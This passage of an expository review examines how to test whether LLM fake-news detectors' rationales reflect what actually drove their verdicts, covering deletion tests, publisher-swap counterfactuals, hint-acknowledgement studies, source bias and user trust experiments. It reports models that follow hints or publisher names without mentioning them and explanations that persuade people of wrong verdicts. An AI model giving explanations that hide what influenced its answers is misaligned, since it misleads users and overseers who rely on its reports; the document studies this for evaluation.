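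A contribution near zero is also ambiguous, because steps, like words, can be redundant. The model generates later steps partly from the earlier ones, so they can repeat what an earlier step established. The tester can address this by deleting a step and everything after it, then letting the model continue from there. If the model writes the same step again, the deletion has tested very little.

### How many steps are enough

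A tester can also look for a small set of steps that is enough to support the verdict. Usually the tester keeps the two or three steps with the largest contributions, deletes the rest and checks whether the model is still about as confident in its verdict. This test is the equivalent, for steps, of the sufficiency test for words.

The result depends on the threshold, and logarithms make it easy to set the wrong one. Suppose a tester wants the selected steps to preserve at least 99% of the model's confidence. With the full rationale at 0.90, the threshold should be 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891, or in logarithms

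log p(y | x, selected steps) ≥ log p(y | x, E) + log 0.99.

Multiplying the log-probability by 0.99, rather than the probability itself, raises the threshold above the full rationale's probability, because the logarithm is negative and the multiplication moves it closer to zero. If the full rationale gives a probability of 0.90, the threshold becomes 0.90^0.99, or about 0.901. The selected steps would then have to make the model slightly more confident than the full rationale did, and a selection that gave exactly the same probability would fail.

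Under the wrong rule, a selection passes mainly when the deleted steps had lowered the verdict's probability. In the example, deleting only the sentence about other towns raises the probability to 0.93, so the remaining three steps pass. Deleting only a repetition that had no effect would leave the probability at 0.90, so the remaining steps would fail. A finding that few rationales are sufficient with two or four steps would be hard to interpret, because many of the selections that failed might be as convincing as the whole text.

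### The model that writes and the model that reads

The formula for a step's contribution doesn't specify which model supplies the probabilities, but the choice matters a great deal. Many commercial services hide token probabilities, and running a large model once for every step of every rationale takes a lot of compute. A tester may therefore be tempted to have a large model write the rationales and a smaller one measure the contributions.

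Suppose the large model labels the Port Ellery headline fake because it lacks an agency name, but its written reason is that the insiders are unnamed. That sentence raises the smaller model's confidence that the story is fake. Deleting it lowers that confidence, so the test gives the sentence a high contribution. This correctly measures the sentence's effect on the smaller model, but it is not evidence that the sentence influenced the large model.

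Such scores measure whether another reader thinks a rationale supports its label. They help find padding or gaps in an argument, but they are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness. The same limit applies if a developer fine-tunes a detector on the highest-scoring rationales. The detector may learn to write compact, well-supported arguments, but only a deletion test on the detector itself can show whether its verdicts depend on them.

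To test the model that wrote the rationale, the tester has to give the shortened text back to that model. If the service hides probabilities, the tester can run each version many times and count the verdicts. For example, the model might answer "fake" in 46 of 50 runs with a step and 31 of 50 without it, a difference of 30 percentage points. Repetition is necessary because verdicts can change between runs of the same prompt, as Lai found with DeepSeek-V3.2.

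Another test corrupts a step instead of deleting it. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy describe a 2023 version in which Lanham and colleagues changed correct lines of mathematical reasoning (for example, "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6") and checked whether the final answer followed the error. The results varied by model and task. A model that ignores the error may not be using its written reasoning, but Madsen, Chandar and Reddy point out that it may also have treated the error as a typo.

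Tests on verifiers can be similarly hard to interpret. A tester could change "Monthly tests found no contaminant" to "Monthly tests found a contaminant" in the rationale and leave the water authority's report unchanged. If the verdict stays at "refuted", the sentence may have had no influence, or the verifier may have reread the report and corrected the sentence, which would be good behaviour. Changing the report as well would remove the contradiction, but the test would no longer isolate the effect of the rationale.

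Each test rests on assumptions like these, so researchers have begun to evaluate the tests themselves. Sun's thesis includes FaithMATE, a framework for examining how reliably existing measures assess the faithfulness of chain-of-thought reasoning.

### Masking the words that a model names

If a model writes its rationale after giving a label, the steps in that rationale can't have affected the label. But if the model names words as its reasons, a tester can hide those words in the original text and ask for the label again. In 2023, Huang and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on 100 short film reviews, asking it to score the importance of each word and its own confidence from 0 to 1. According to Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, the approach failed because the scores were poorly calibrated and ChatGPT tended not to choose a sentiment when words were missing.

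Madsen, Chandar and Reddy ask a model to classify a text and allow it to answer "unknown". They then ask for the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". A program replaces those words with a placeholder, and the model classifies the altered text in a new session, where it can't see its earlier answers. The explanation counts as faithful if the model now answers "unknown".

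They tested two related kinds of explanation in a similar way. In a *redaction*, the model itself hides the important words. In a *counterfactual*, the model edits the text to reverse its own answer, and the explanation passes if the model gives the opposite answer in the new session.

The experiments covered four tasks, none of them about news: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (IMDb), answering simple questions about where a person is (bAbI), answering multiple-choice questions about stories (MCTest), and judging whether one text implies another (RTE). The models were two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon, plus Mistral 7B, all from 2023. The results include only texts that the model had first classified correctly.

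| Explanation | More faithful | Less faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Llama 2 and Mistral on film reviews | Falcon on every task |
| Important words | Llama 2 70B on bAbI and RTE; Mistral on film reviews | Llama 2 7B and Falcon 7B |
| Redaction | Llama 2 70B on bAbI and RTE; Falcon 40B on film reviews and MCTest | Falcon 40B on bAbI, where the 7B version did better |

No model gave faithful explanations throughout, and neither a model's size nor an easy task guaranteed them. Rewording the prompts made little difference to Llama 2 70B, so its failures weren't due to one unlucky phrasing. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy conclude that people shouldn't generally trust a model's explanations of itself, and that there is no reason to trust freer explanations that this kind of check can't test. The results may not hold for today's much stronger models, but they show that a developer can't assume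 a model that explains itself faithfully on one task will do so on another.

They acknowledge that failing the test is also less informative than passing it. Redundant cues can cause a failure here too, and the pass-or-fail result does not register smaller effects, such as a fall in confidence from 0.95 to 0.60. A model could pass too easily by naming nearly every word, although they did not see this happen. A random control would help, as in other deletion tests.

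When this test is used on a fake-news detector, the model needs to be allowed to answer "unknown". Suppose a model calls the Port Ellery headline fake and cites the words "Shocking" and "insiders". The tester hides both words and asks again. If the model can only answer "fake" or "real", it may choose "fake" simply because the text looks damaged, as the BERT detectors in Guettl's thesis apparently did with blank texts. If it still answers "fake" when "unknown" is allowed, its answer may be based on the implausibility of the claim about memory loss, regardless of the headline's tone.

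To test a verifier, the tester would hide the named words in the evidence and leave the claim intact, as Madsen, Chandar and Reddy did with the longer text in RTE. If the verdict stays the same, the verifier may be relying on the claim's wording or on memory. An unchanged verdict may mean the same thing in tests that remove or swap whole pieces of evidence.

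## Tests that change the news item and check what the written reasons mention

When a detector gives its verdict before its rationale, a tester can change the news item instead of the rationale. The tester alters one property of the item, such as the publisher's name, and checks whether the verdict changes. If it does, the property influenced the verdict, and a faithful rationale should mention it. If the verdict stays the same, a rationale that gives the property as a reason is suspect. The test needs only the detector's ordinary replies, so it also works on commercial models that don't provide token probabilities.

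### Changing only the publisher

Suppose a prompted detector receives the Port Ellery headline with a publisher's name above it. One version names the Ellery Courier, an established local newspaper, and the other names the Daily Jolt, a gossip site. The detector replies as follows:

| Publisher | Verdict | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Ellery Courier | Real | "The story names the town and attributes the claim to insiders." |
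| Daily Jolt | Fake | "The story relies on unnamed insiders and cites no medical study." |

Both rationales describe the headline accurately, but they can't explain why the verdicts differ, because both versions mention insiders and neither cites a study. Only the publisher can explain the difference, and neither rationale mentions it. A moderator who read the second rationale would wrongly expect the detector to reject the same story from the Courier.

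Verdicts can flip by chance, so the tester should run each version many times. If the detector labels the item "fake" in 20 of 100 runs with the Courier's name and 80 of 100 with the Jolt's, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

To grade a detector, the tester repeats this over many articles. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, sort the results by two yes-or-no questions: whether the change altered the decision (*influence*) and whether the explanation cites the change (*mention*). Changing the publisher of 100 articles might give these counts:

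| | Rationale mentions the publisher | Rationale doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changed | 10 | 20 |
| Verdict unchanged | 10 | 60 |

Some tests use only the top row. By that measure, the detector disclosed the publisher's influence in 10 of 30 cases, or 33%. But a detector could score 100% by mentioning the publisher in every rationale, and readers would still not know when the publisher mattered. Using all four cells avoids this. The correlation between influence and mention is

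φ = (10 × 60 − 20 × 10) / √(30 × 70 × 20 × 80) ≈ 0.22.

It would be 1 if the rationales mentioned the publisher exactly when it changed the verdict, and 0 if mentions were unrelated to influence.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) also measures influence by how far the model's probabilities move, which registers effects too small to change the verdict. In one of its examples, which isn't about news, the model judges how two sentences are related. Inserting the word "grayish" moved the model from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% in "entailment", but its explanation didn't mention the word.

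### *Walk the Talk*

The publisher is only one of many properties that could matter. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that tests every *concept* in a question, meaning a property that people would describe in ordinary terms, such as a job applicant's age. It has five steps:

1. An auxiliary language model lists the concepts in the question and other values each could take.
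2. The auxiliary model rewrites the question, changing or removing one concept and leaving the rest alone.
3. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers.
4. A statistical model estimates how far each change shifted the answers.
5. The auxiliary model reads the explanations and records which concepts they present as influential.

The *causal effect* of concept C in question x is

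CE(x, C) = average over c′ of D( P(Y | x with C changed to c′) ‖ P(Y | x) ),

where Y is the answer and c′ runs over the other values of C. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The *explanation-implied effect*, EE(x, C), is the share of explanations that present C as an influence, averaged over the original and altered versions. *Causal concept faithfulness* is the correlation between the two across all the concepts in the question:

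F(x) = corr( CE(x, C), EE(x, C) ).

The score for a dataset is the average of F(x) over its questions.

Here is how the definition would apply to the Port Ellery headline, starting from the version with the Courier's name:

| Change to the item | "Fake" in 100 runs | Causal effect | Rationales citing the concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | | |
| Publisher becomes the Daily Jolt | 80 | 0.83 | 5% |
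| "Insiders say" removed | 10 | 0.04 | 90% |
| Another town named | 21 | 0.00 | 2% |

The correlation between the last two columns is −0.44. The rationales nearly always cite the insiders, who have little effect on the detector's output, and rarely cite the publisher, which has the largest effect.

Fifty answers per version give only a rough estimate of an effect, so Matton and colleagues used a Bayesian hierarchical model, which combines information from different questions. It assumes that concepts of the same kind, such as people's social identities, have effects of similar size across a dataset, though not necessarily in the same direction. The model therefore pulls an uncertain estimate for one question towards what is typical for that kind of concept. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, they used a second hierarchical model to combine information across questions when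 estimating the correlations.

They tested three models on 30 questions from each of two datasets, neither of which involves news. One has ambiguous questions about two people, designed to reveal social bias, and the other has questions from medical licensing exams. The brackets give 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
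| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models with confidence, but they all lie above zero, so the explanations carried some information about what influenced the answers.

For some questions, the explanations left out information that affected the answer. One question asked who was generally incompetent, a rich man checking an oven's temperature or a low-income man asking for help with measurements. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined" and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. When the auxiliary model removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who asked for help. No explanation cited wealth, which had a causal effect of 0.64, but every explanation cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of 0.03. Matton and colleagues attribute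 the pattern to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements that could be prejudiced. In one medical question, Claude never cited the patient's mental status, the concept with the largest effect (0.32), but almost always cited the vital signs (0.07).

Scores for single questions can be unreliable. In the question about the two men, all three concepts had an effect of 0.03 on Claude, so it had almost no influence to report. Its score was still 0.45, with an interval from −0.18 to 1.00, and the hierarchical model based that estimate partly on other questions. Matton and colleagues also acknowledge that the auxiliary model makes mistakes and that the method can fail when concepts are correlated. The second problem would often arise with news, where an agency's name and its house style appear together.

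### Hints that models follow without mentioning

Most of the evidence about omissions comes from a simpler edit, in which researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. None of these experiments used news. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the best-known one, by Chen and colleagues (2025), used multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time.

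An experiment from January 2026 used more than 9,000 test cases to check whether 11 models mentioned hints they were given. The models almost never mentioned the hints unprompted, but when asked directly, they reported having noticed them. Telling the models that someone was watching made no difference. They were most likely to follow hints that appealed to the user's preferences, and least likely to report those hints.

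When the models were required to report hints, they did, but they also reported hints that didn't exist, and their accuracy fell. A developer who adds "state whether the publisher affected your verdict" to a detector's prompt could have the same problem. The rationales would mention the publisher more often in both rows of the four-cell table, and the correlation might not improve. The developer should at least test the prompt on articles that name no publisher and count how often the detector claims that one affected its verdict.

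A model can mention harmful hints far more often than helpful ones. In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) tested DeepSeek R1 on 445 logic puzzles. R1 acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but a helpful hint in fewer than 2%. It also rechecked its answers significantly less often when the hint was helpful, which suggests that the hint affected how it worked. If R1 had solved the puzzles without using the hint, leaving it out would have been faithful. If detectors behave similarly, they might mention a publisher's name when it conflicts with the content of a story and leave it out when the two agree.

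Newer models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints. Young tested 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint as Chen and colleagues. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did.

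These rates also depend on which text the researchers read. Reasoning models write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer. Young searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young infers that the models suppress what they have recognised, though a short answer also omits many other details. The lower figure is more relevant to news detectors, because an interface that displays a one-sentence rationale shows readers the answer and not the thinking.

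Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint also requires judgement. Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same cases, and the overall acknowledgement rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that a model might follow to please the user, some of the classifiers agreed with each other little more than expected by chance. A test that changes the named publisher would face the same difficulty if a rationale called a story "typical of low-quality outlets", since the phrase may refer to the publisher or only to the writing.

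### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithfulness with incompleteness. A short text can't describe everything that influenced a model's answer, so it may leave out the hint and still be accurate about the rest. They ran the usual hint test on three small models with reasoning questions, and it classed at least 80% of the explanations as unfaithful. In one of their other tests on the same explanations, they replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In many settings it changed for more than 20% of the explanations, so in those cases the model had been using reasoning that never mentioned the hint.

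They also sampled many explanations for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and hints attributed to a professor, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. They take this as a sign that single explanations are often merely incomplete. For hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, taking more samples hardly raised this chance.

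The objection is sound about definitions, but it does little to help someone reading a detector's verdict. If each explanation had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89% of the time. Readers normally see one explanation, and in this example 87% of them would see one that doesn't mention the hint. When the publisher's name alone has changed a verdict from "real" to "fake", an explanation that cites only the unnamed insiders leaves out the fact a moderator most needs, whether we call it unfaithful or incomplete.

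Training can reduce omissions. Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned two models with eight billion parameters on everyday reasoning tasks. They inserted words or phrases into the questions and rewarded a model when its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not. This reward discourages the false reports that a blanket instruction produces. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and to 0.69 on one set of questions that the models hadn't trained on. In another experiment, models trained only to predict which insertions would change their answers learned to do so, but their explanations still didn't mention those insertions reliably.

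The improvement carried over poorly to other kinds of edit. Training on random insertions made Llama 3.1 8B somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training on opinions didn't help with random insertions, and Qwen3 8B showed no transfer in either direction. A detector trained to disclose the influence of publishers' names might therefore still fail to disclose the influence of tone.

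### Entertainment news and hard news

Lai compared how often four prompted models called real articles fake. The articles came from GossipCop and included 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 pieces of hard news, such as reports on court cases.

| Model | Entertainment called fake | Hard news called fake | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 |
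| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 |

The gaps for DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 are far too large to be due to chance, while those for Claude and Gemini are indistinguishable from zero. But the groups contain different articles, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of genre. For example, entertainment stories may also cite fewer official sources or concern less familiar people.

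Lai's test, reported earlier, rewrote 50 entertainment stories as hard news and comes closer to the design described above. After the rewriting, DeepSeek corrected three of its five errors and made three new ones, while GPT-5.2 corrected two of its eleven and made seven new ones. Claude went from one error to two and Gemini from none to one. Since DeepSeek often changes its verdict even when the input is the same, the rewriting may not have caused its six changes.

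Lai coded what the models' rationales mentioned but did not measure whether private-life content or genre had influenced the verdicts, which is the other half of the test. A single analyst did the coding, and 29 of the 85 rationales didn't clearly express distrust of either private-life claims or entertainment journalism.

In one pilot experiment, Lai modified the prompt to remind GPT-5.2 that celebrity events are often verifiable through public records and official statements, and that a private topic is not a reason to treat a story as unverifiable. If the models' stated worry about private life had caused the errors, this reminder should have removed many of them. It corrected 2 of the 33 errors and changed eight other verdicts from "real" to "fake". This indirectly suggests that the stated worry may not have been the cause, but GPT-5.2 may also have disregarded the reminder, and the sample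 was small.

Another prompt, which told the model it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism, corrected 77 of 155 errors by DeepSeek without making it noticeably worse at catching fake stories. Some of those corrections may also be noise. The same prompt corrected only 3 of 33 errors by GPT-5.2. The DeepSeek result shows that the wording of the prompt influenced the verdicts, but it doesn't show which feature of the articles had caused the errors.

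### Source labels

In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) changed only the stated author of a text. Four models wrote 4,800 short opinion statements on topics such as vaccine mandates and the war in Ukraine. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement under ten conditions, including no stated author, "a person", "a person from China" and "a person from France". This produced 192,000 ratings, each with a short explanation.

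All four models rated the statements lower when they were attributed to a person from China than when no author was stated. DeepSeek Reasoner's ratings fell the most, by an average of about 6 points on a 100-point scale. On politics and international relations, its ratings fell by about 24 points, Grok 2's by 14, and those of OpenAI's o3-mini by less than 3.

In the examples that Germani and Spitale discuss, the explanations mention the source. DeepSeek Reasoner gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85 points when the author was "a person" and 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation for the 0 mentioned the expectation that a Chinese person would support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95 to 0 when the author became "a person from the USA", and its explanation mentioned the mismatch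 with the American system. These are strange reasons for disagreeing with a statement, but the explanations do identify the change that lowered the scores.

Germani and Spitale chose these examples to illustrate large effects, and they analysed only the ratings statistically. They didn't count how often the explanations mentioned the author when a rating changed and when it didn't. Their data are public, so another researcher could make that count without running any models. The result would still concern agreement with opinions, which is a different task from judging whether a news story is true.

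In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed vision-language models screenshots of news articles and changed only the publisher. Their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered yes or no to whether the page was a credible news source. Averaged over the same six articles, its preference for "yes" over "no" corresponded to a probability of 99.8% with The New York Times at the top of the page and about 1% with the National Enquirer. The publisher's name or logo overrode the article's content in a way that a named author or the page layout did not. Pages from respected publishers were still rated credible when Liao and Cao added warning signs such as poor sourcing to the articles.

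The question was about the source, so some reliance on the publisher was appropriate, and a detector judging the story itself might rely on it less. The model gave one-word answers, so there were no written reasons to compare with the effect. Liao and Cao also cite work by Khan and colleagues on twelve text-only models, whose preferences for certain sources persisted even when the prompt told the models to ignore them. A detector given such an instruction could keep using the publisher's name, and the instruction could make it less likely to mention the name in its reasons.

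### Keywords for credibility ratings

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, had six models rate 2,286 news outlets as reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages and supply keywords for their ratings. An earlier version of the work, *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), prints the prompt, which has the models give the rating first and then words from the page that were "determinant for your classification". In that format, the keywords couldn't have affected the rating. Common keywords for unreliable outlets included "trump", "biden" and "deep state".

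Loru and colleagues treat the keywords as indirect evidence of how the models judge. They didn't remove the keywords from the pages and ask for new ratings, so it is unclear whether "deep state" lowered any outlet's rating or the models picked it out afterwards as a typical sign of unreliability.

In another experiment, they removed the entire homepage and gave the models only the outlet's web address. Measured against the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that employs people to assess news sites, Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 of 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini had 0.79 and 0.77. The models could therefore produce most of their correct ratings without the words they had listed as determinant. This is a good reason to doubt that the keywords show what the models used, though it isn't proof. An outlet's identity and its content may be redundant cues, so the models may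 still have used those words when the page was there. An easy, direct test would be to keep the homepage, replace the outlet's name and address throughout, and see whether the rating or the keywords change.

### How much rests on other tasks

Lai, Germani and Spitale, and Loru and colleagues all collected verdicts or ratings together with the models' reasons, but none systematically compared the reasons with measured effects. The news experiments show that prompted models can respond to a source's identity and may treat genres differently. The figures for how often written reasons omit an influence come from multiple-choice questions, logic puzzles, social-bias questions and medical exams. This part of the case against detectors' written reasons is therefore almost entirely inferred from other tasks.

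Omission rates could be lower for news. A model trained to give respectable reasons might leave out a hint in an exam question because the hint is an improper reason for an answer. A publisher's record is a respectable reason to doubt a story, and the explanations that Germani and Spitale quote openly mention the author's nationality. The rates could also be higher, because a detector that gives its label first and then a single sentence has less room to mention an influence than a reasoning model that writes several paragraphs. Writing style and genre are less respectable reasons than the publisher, so omission rates might also differ between cues within the same detector.

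Measuring this directly would not be expensive. Running Lai's prompt 20 times on each of 200 articles under each of two publishers' names would take 8,000 short requests per model, and the replies would fill all four cells of the table for that cue.

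## Trust in explained verdicts, in experiments and in deployed detectors

People who read a detector's explanation rarely have the results of a faithfulness test. They see a verdict and some reasons, and have to decide whether to believe the verdict. User studies measure how the reasons affect that decision.

### What a user study can measure

An explanation may help readers notice when a detector is wrong, or it may only make them agree with it more often. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to include wrong verdicts in the study and compare the share of correct verdicts that readers accept with the share of wrong ones they accept. Persuasion raises both shares, while better judgement widens the gap between them.

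Accuracy alone can hide the difference. If the detector is right with probability q, and readers who reject its verdict choose the opposite one, their accuracy is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − b).

Suppose readers without explanations accept 70% of correct verdicts and 50% of wrong ones, and explanations raise these figures to 90% and 70%. The gap between the two acceptance rates stays at 20 percentage points. If the detector is right 80% of the time, the readers' accuracy still rises from 66% to 78%, because they accept more verdicts and most of the verdicts are correct. If the detector is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 60%.

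Neither outcome measures faithfulness. If a detector calls the Port Ellery headline fake because it lacks an agency name, a faithful explanation might lead readers to reject a correct verdict, while an unfaithful one that cites the water authority's tests would help them reach the right answer. Some studies ask participants to predict what the detector will do with other items. This comes closer to testing faithfulness, although participants can predict wrongly because they misunderstood a faithful explanation.

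### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

An early experiment shows how much the effect of chatbot explanations depends on the model being right. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 deliberately difficult claims each from the FM2 dataset. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Four other groups of 16 also saw either Wikipedia passages, ChatGPT's explanation, its arguments for both sides, or the passages and the explanation together. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) gave the right verdict for 78% of the claims.

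| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, participants were 74% accurate with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% with the claim alone. Reading the explanation took about one minute per claim, and reading the passages took about two and a half minutes. But when the explanation was wrong, participants accepted its verdict 65% of the time.

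People were about as accurate with explanations as with passages, but this result depends on how often ChatGPT was right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, people would do better with explanations only if the model was right more than about 70% of the time. This figure is rough because each group had only 16 people, and the claims ChatGPT got wrong may also have been harder for people to judge.

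Showing participants arguments for both sides made them rely less on wrong explanations, but also made them less accurate when ChatGPT had been right. ChatGPT could invent support for either side. For example, one false claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins. ChatGPT repeated this in its supporting argument but correctly ranked him fifth in its opposing argument.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of a wrong explanation from that of a wrong label. Their 589 American participants made 11,780 ratings of news headlines, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could revise it. Some participants saw only a label, while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3. Each participant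 received both correct and deceptive feedback.

A deceptive label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines after a deceptive explanation.

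Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They did not preregister this comparison, and it may exaggerate how persuasive deception is, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one.

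The researchers produced each explanation by giving GPT-3 the headline and having it complete "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". GPT-3 had not chosen the verdict, so even the explanations called "honest" were not faithful accounts of how a detector had reached a verdict.

Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation's conclusion didn't follow from its reasons. In the study by Si and colleagues, contradictions within the explanation accounted for 41% of the cases in which people who saw only the explanation correctly rejected it. Readers can sometimes notice faulty reasoning, but an invented fact in a coherent argument is harder to catch.

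Models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 can also argue convincingly for false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with a model instructed to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially move beliefs in both directions, and participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the theory. A later correction reversed the effect. Because the model was told to persuade, the study shows what such models can do, but not how often a fact-checking model would mislead people.

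### Reasoning traces and arguments written afterwards

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared a reasoning model's thinking text, or *reasoning trace*, with other explanations. They used questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam instead of news. They assigned 25 high school graduates to each of five conditions and paid a bonus for correct judgements. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong.

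| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' figures, every kind of explanation widened the gap, and the full reasoning trace widened it as much as arguments for and against did. These results are more favourable to the other explanations than the paper's conclusion, which is that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments are persuasive without being informative and that only arguments for and against improve people's judgement. *False trust*, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest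 without any explanation (47.3%) and lowest with arguments for and against (40.9%).

Participants accepted wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided arguments. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the seven-point difference from showing the answer alone could easily be chance.

The participants' ratings are more relevant to faithfulness. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the full traces. Yet a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote those arguments after R1 had answered, so unlike the trace, they could not have influenced the answer. Whether people feel they understand a model is therefore a poor guide to whether they have been shown its reasons.

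### Evidence beside the verdict

Access to the evidence can change how people use an explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants saw a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, the model's confidence and two documents they could open. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the model's level of certainty, and a control group saw neither. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

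The control group used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. With reasons for the verdict, the figures were similar, at 76% and 39%, and the type of explanation had no significant effect. Participants named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than any other source of information. But those who saw written reasons were less likely to open both documents for every claim: 55% and 57% did so in the two groups, compared with 83% in the control group.

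The list of reasons for the verdict began with "The parts of the evidence with the most impact", which is a claim about what influenced the model. Qwen wrote the list when asked to explain the verdict, and the researchers lightly edited it. They didn't remove the listed parts to see whether the verdict changed. One participant wrote that the explanations sometimes made it possible to "spot errors in the AI's logic". The participant may have found real errors in the explanations, but it is unknown whether those errors produced the verdict.

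A 2026 experiment led by researchers at Penn State compared two kinds of reason directly. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When an AI Says It Is False*, showed 291 American adults simulated social media posts that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had supposedly checked. Participants saw one of three types of explanation:

- Evidence-based explanations cited information that contradicted the post.
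- Feature-based explanations pointed to suspicious wording.
- "Black box" labels marked the post as false without giving a reason.

The posts used six headlines of varying credibility. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) reports that participants preferred some explanation to none. They trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally because two beliefs about AI offset each other: that it is objective and precise, and that it lacks human judgement. Evidence-based explanations made the second belief more likely to come to mind, but participants understood them better than feature-based ones.

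The study measured trust, but not whether a particular verdict deserved it. Its results could lead an operator to choose the wrong explanation format for a fine-tuned encoder that reads only headlines. Such a detector can't have used outside evidence, so only the less popular explanation, the one about wording, could be faithful. Adding a paragraph of evidence might make the detector easier to understand and more useful, but it would describe information the detector never received.

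Other studies find that trust depends on presentation. *Can professional or AI fact checking protect trust in journalism* (2026) reports an experiment with 526 people in which describing the checking process narrowed the gap between political groups in how credible they found the fact-checker. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied chatbot answers based on retrieved documents. Showing the supporting passages raised trust in factual answers, but trust didn't always follow answer quality. An operator therefore can't rely on trust ratings instead of checking whether the sources support the verdict.

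### Predicting what the detector will do

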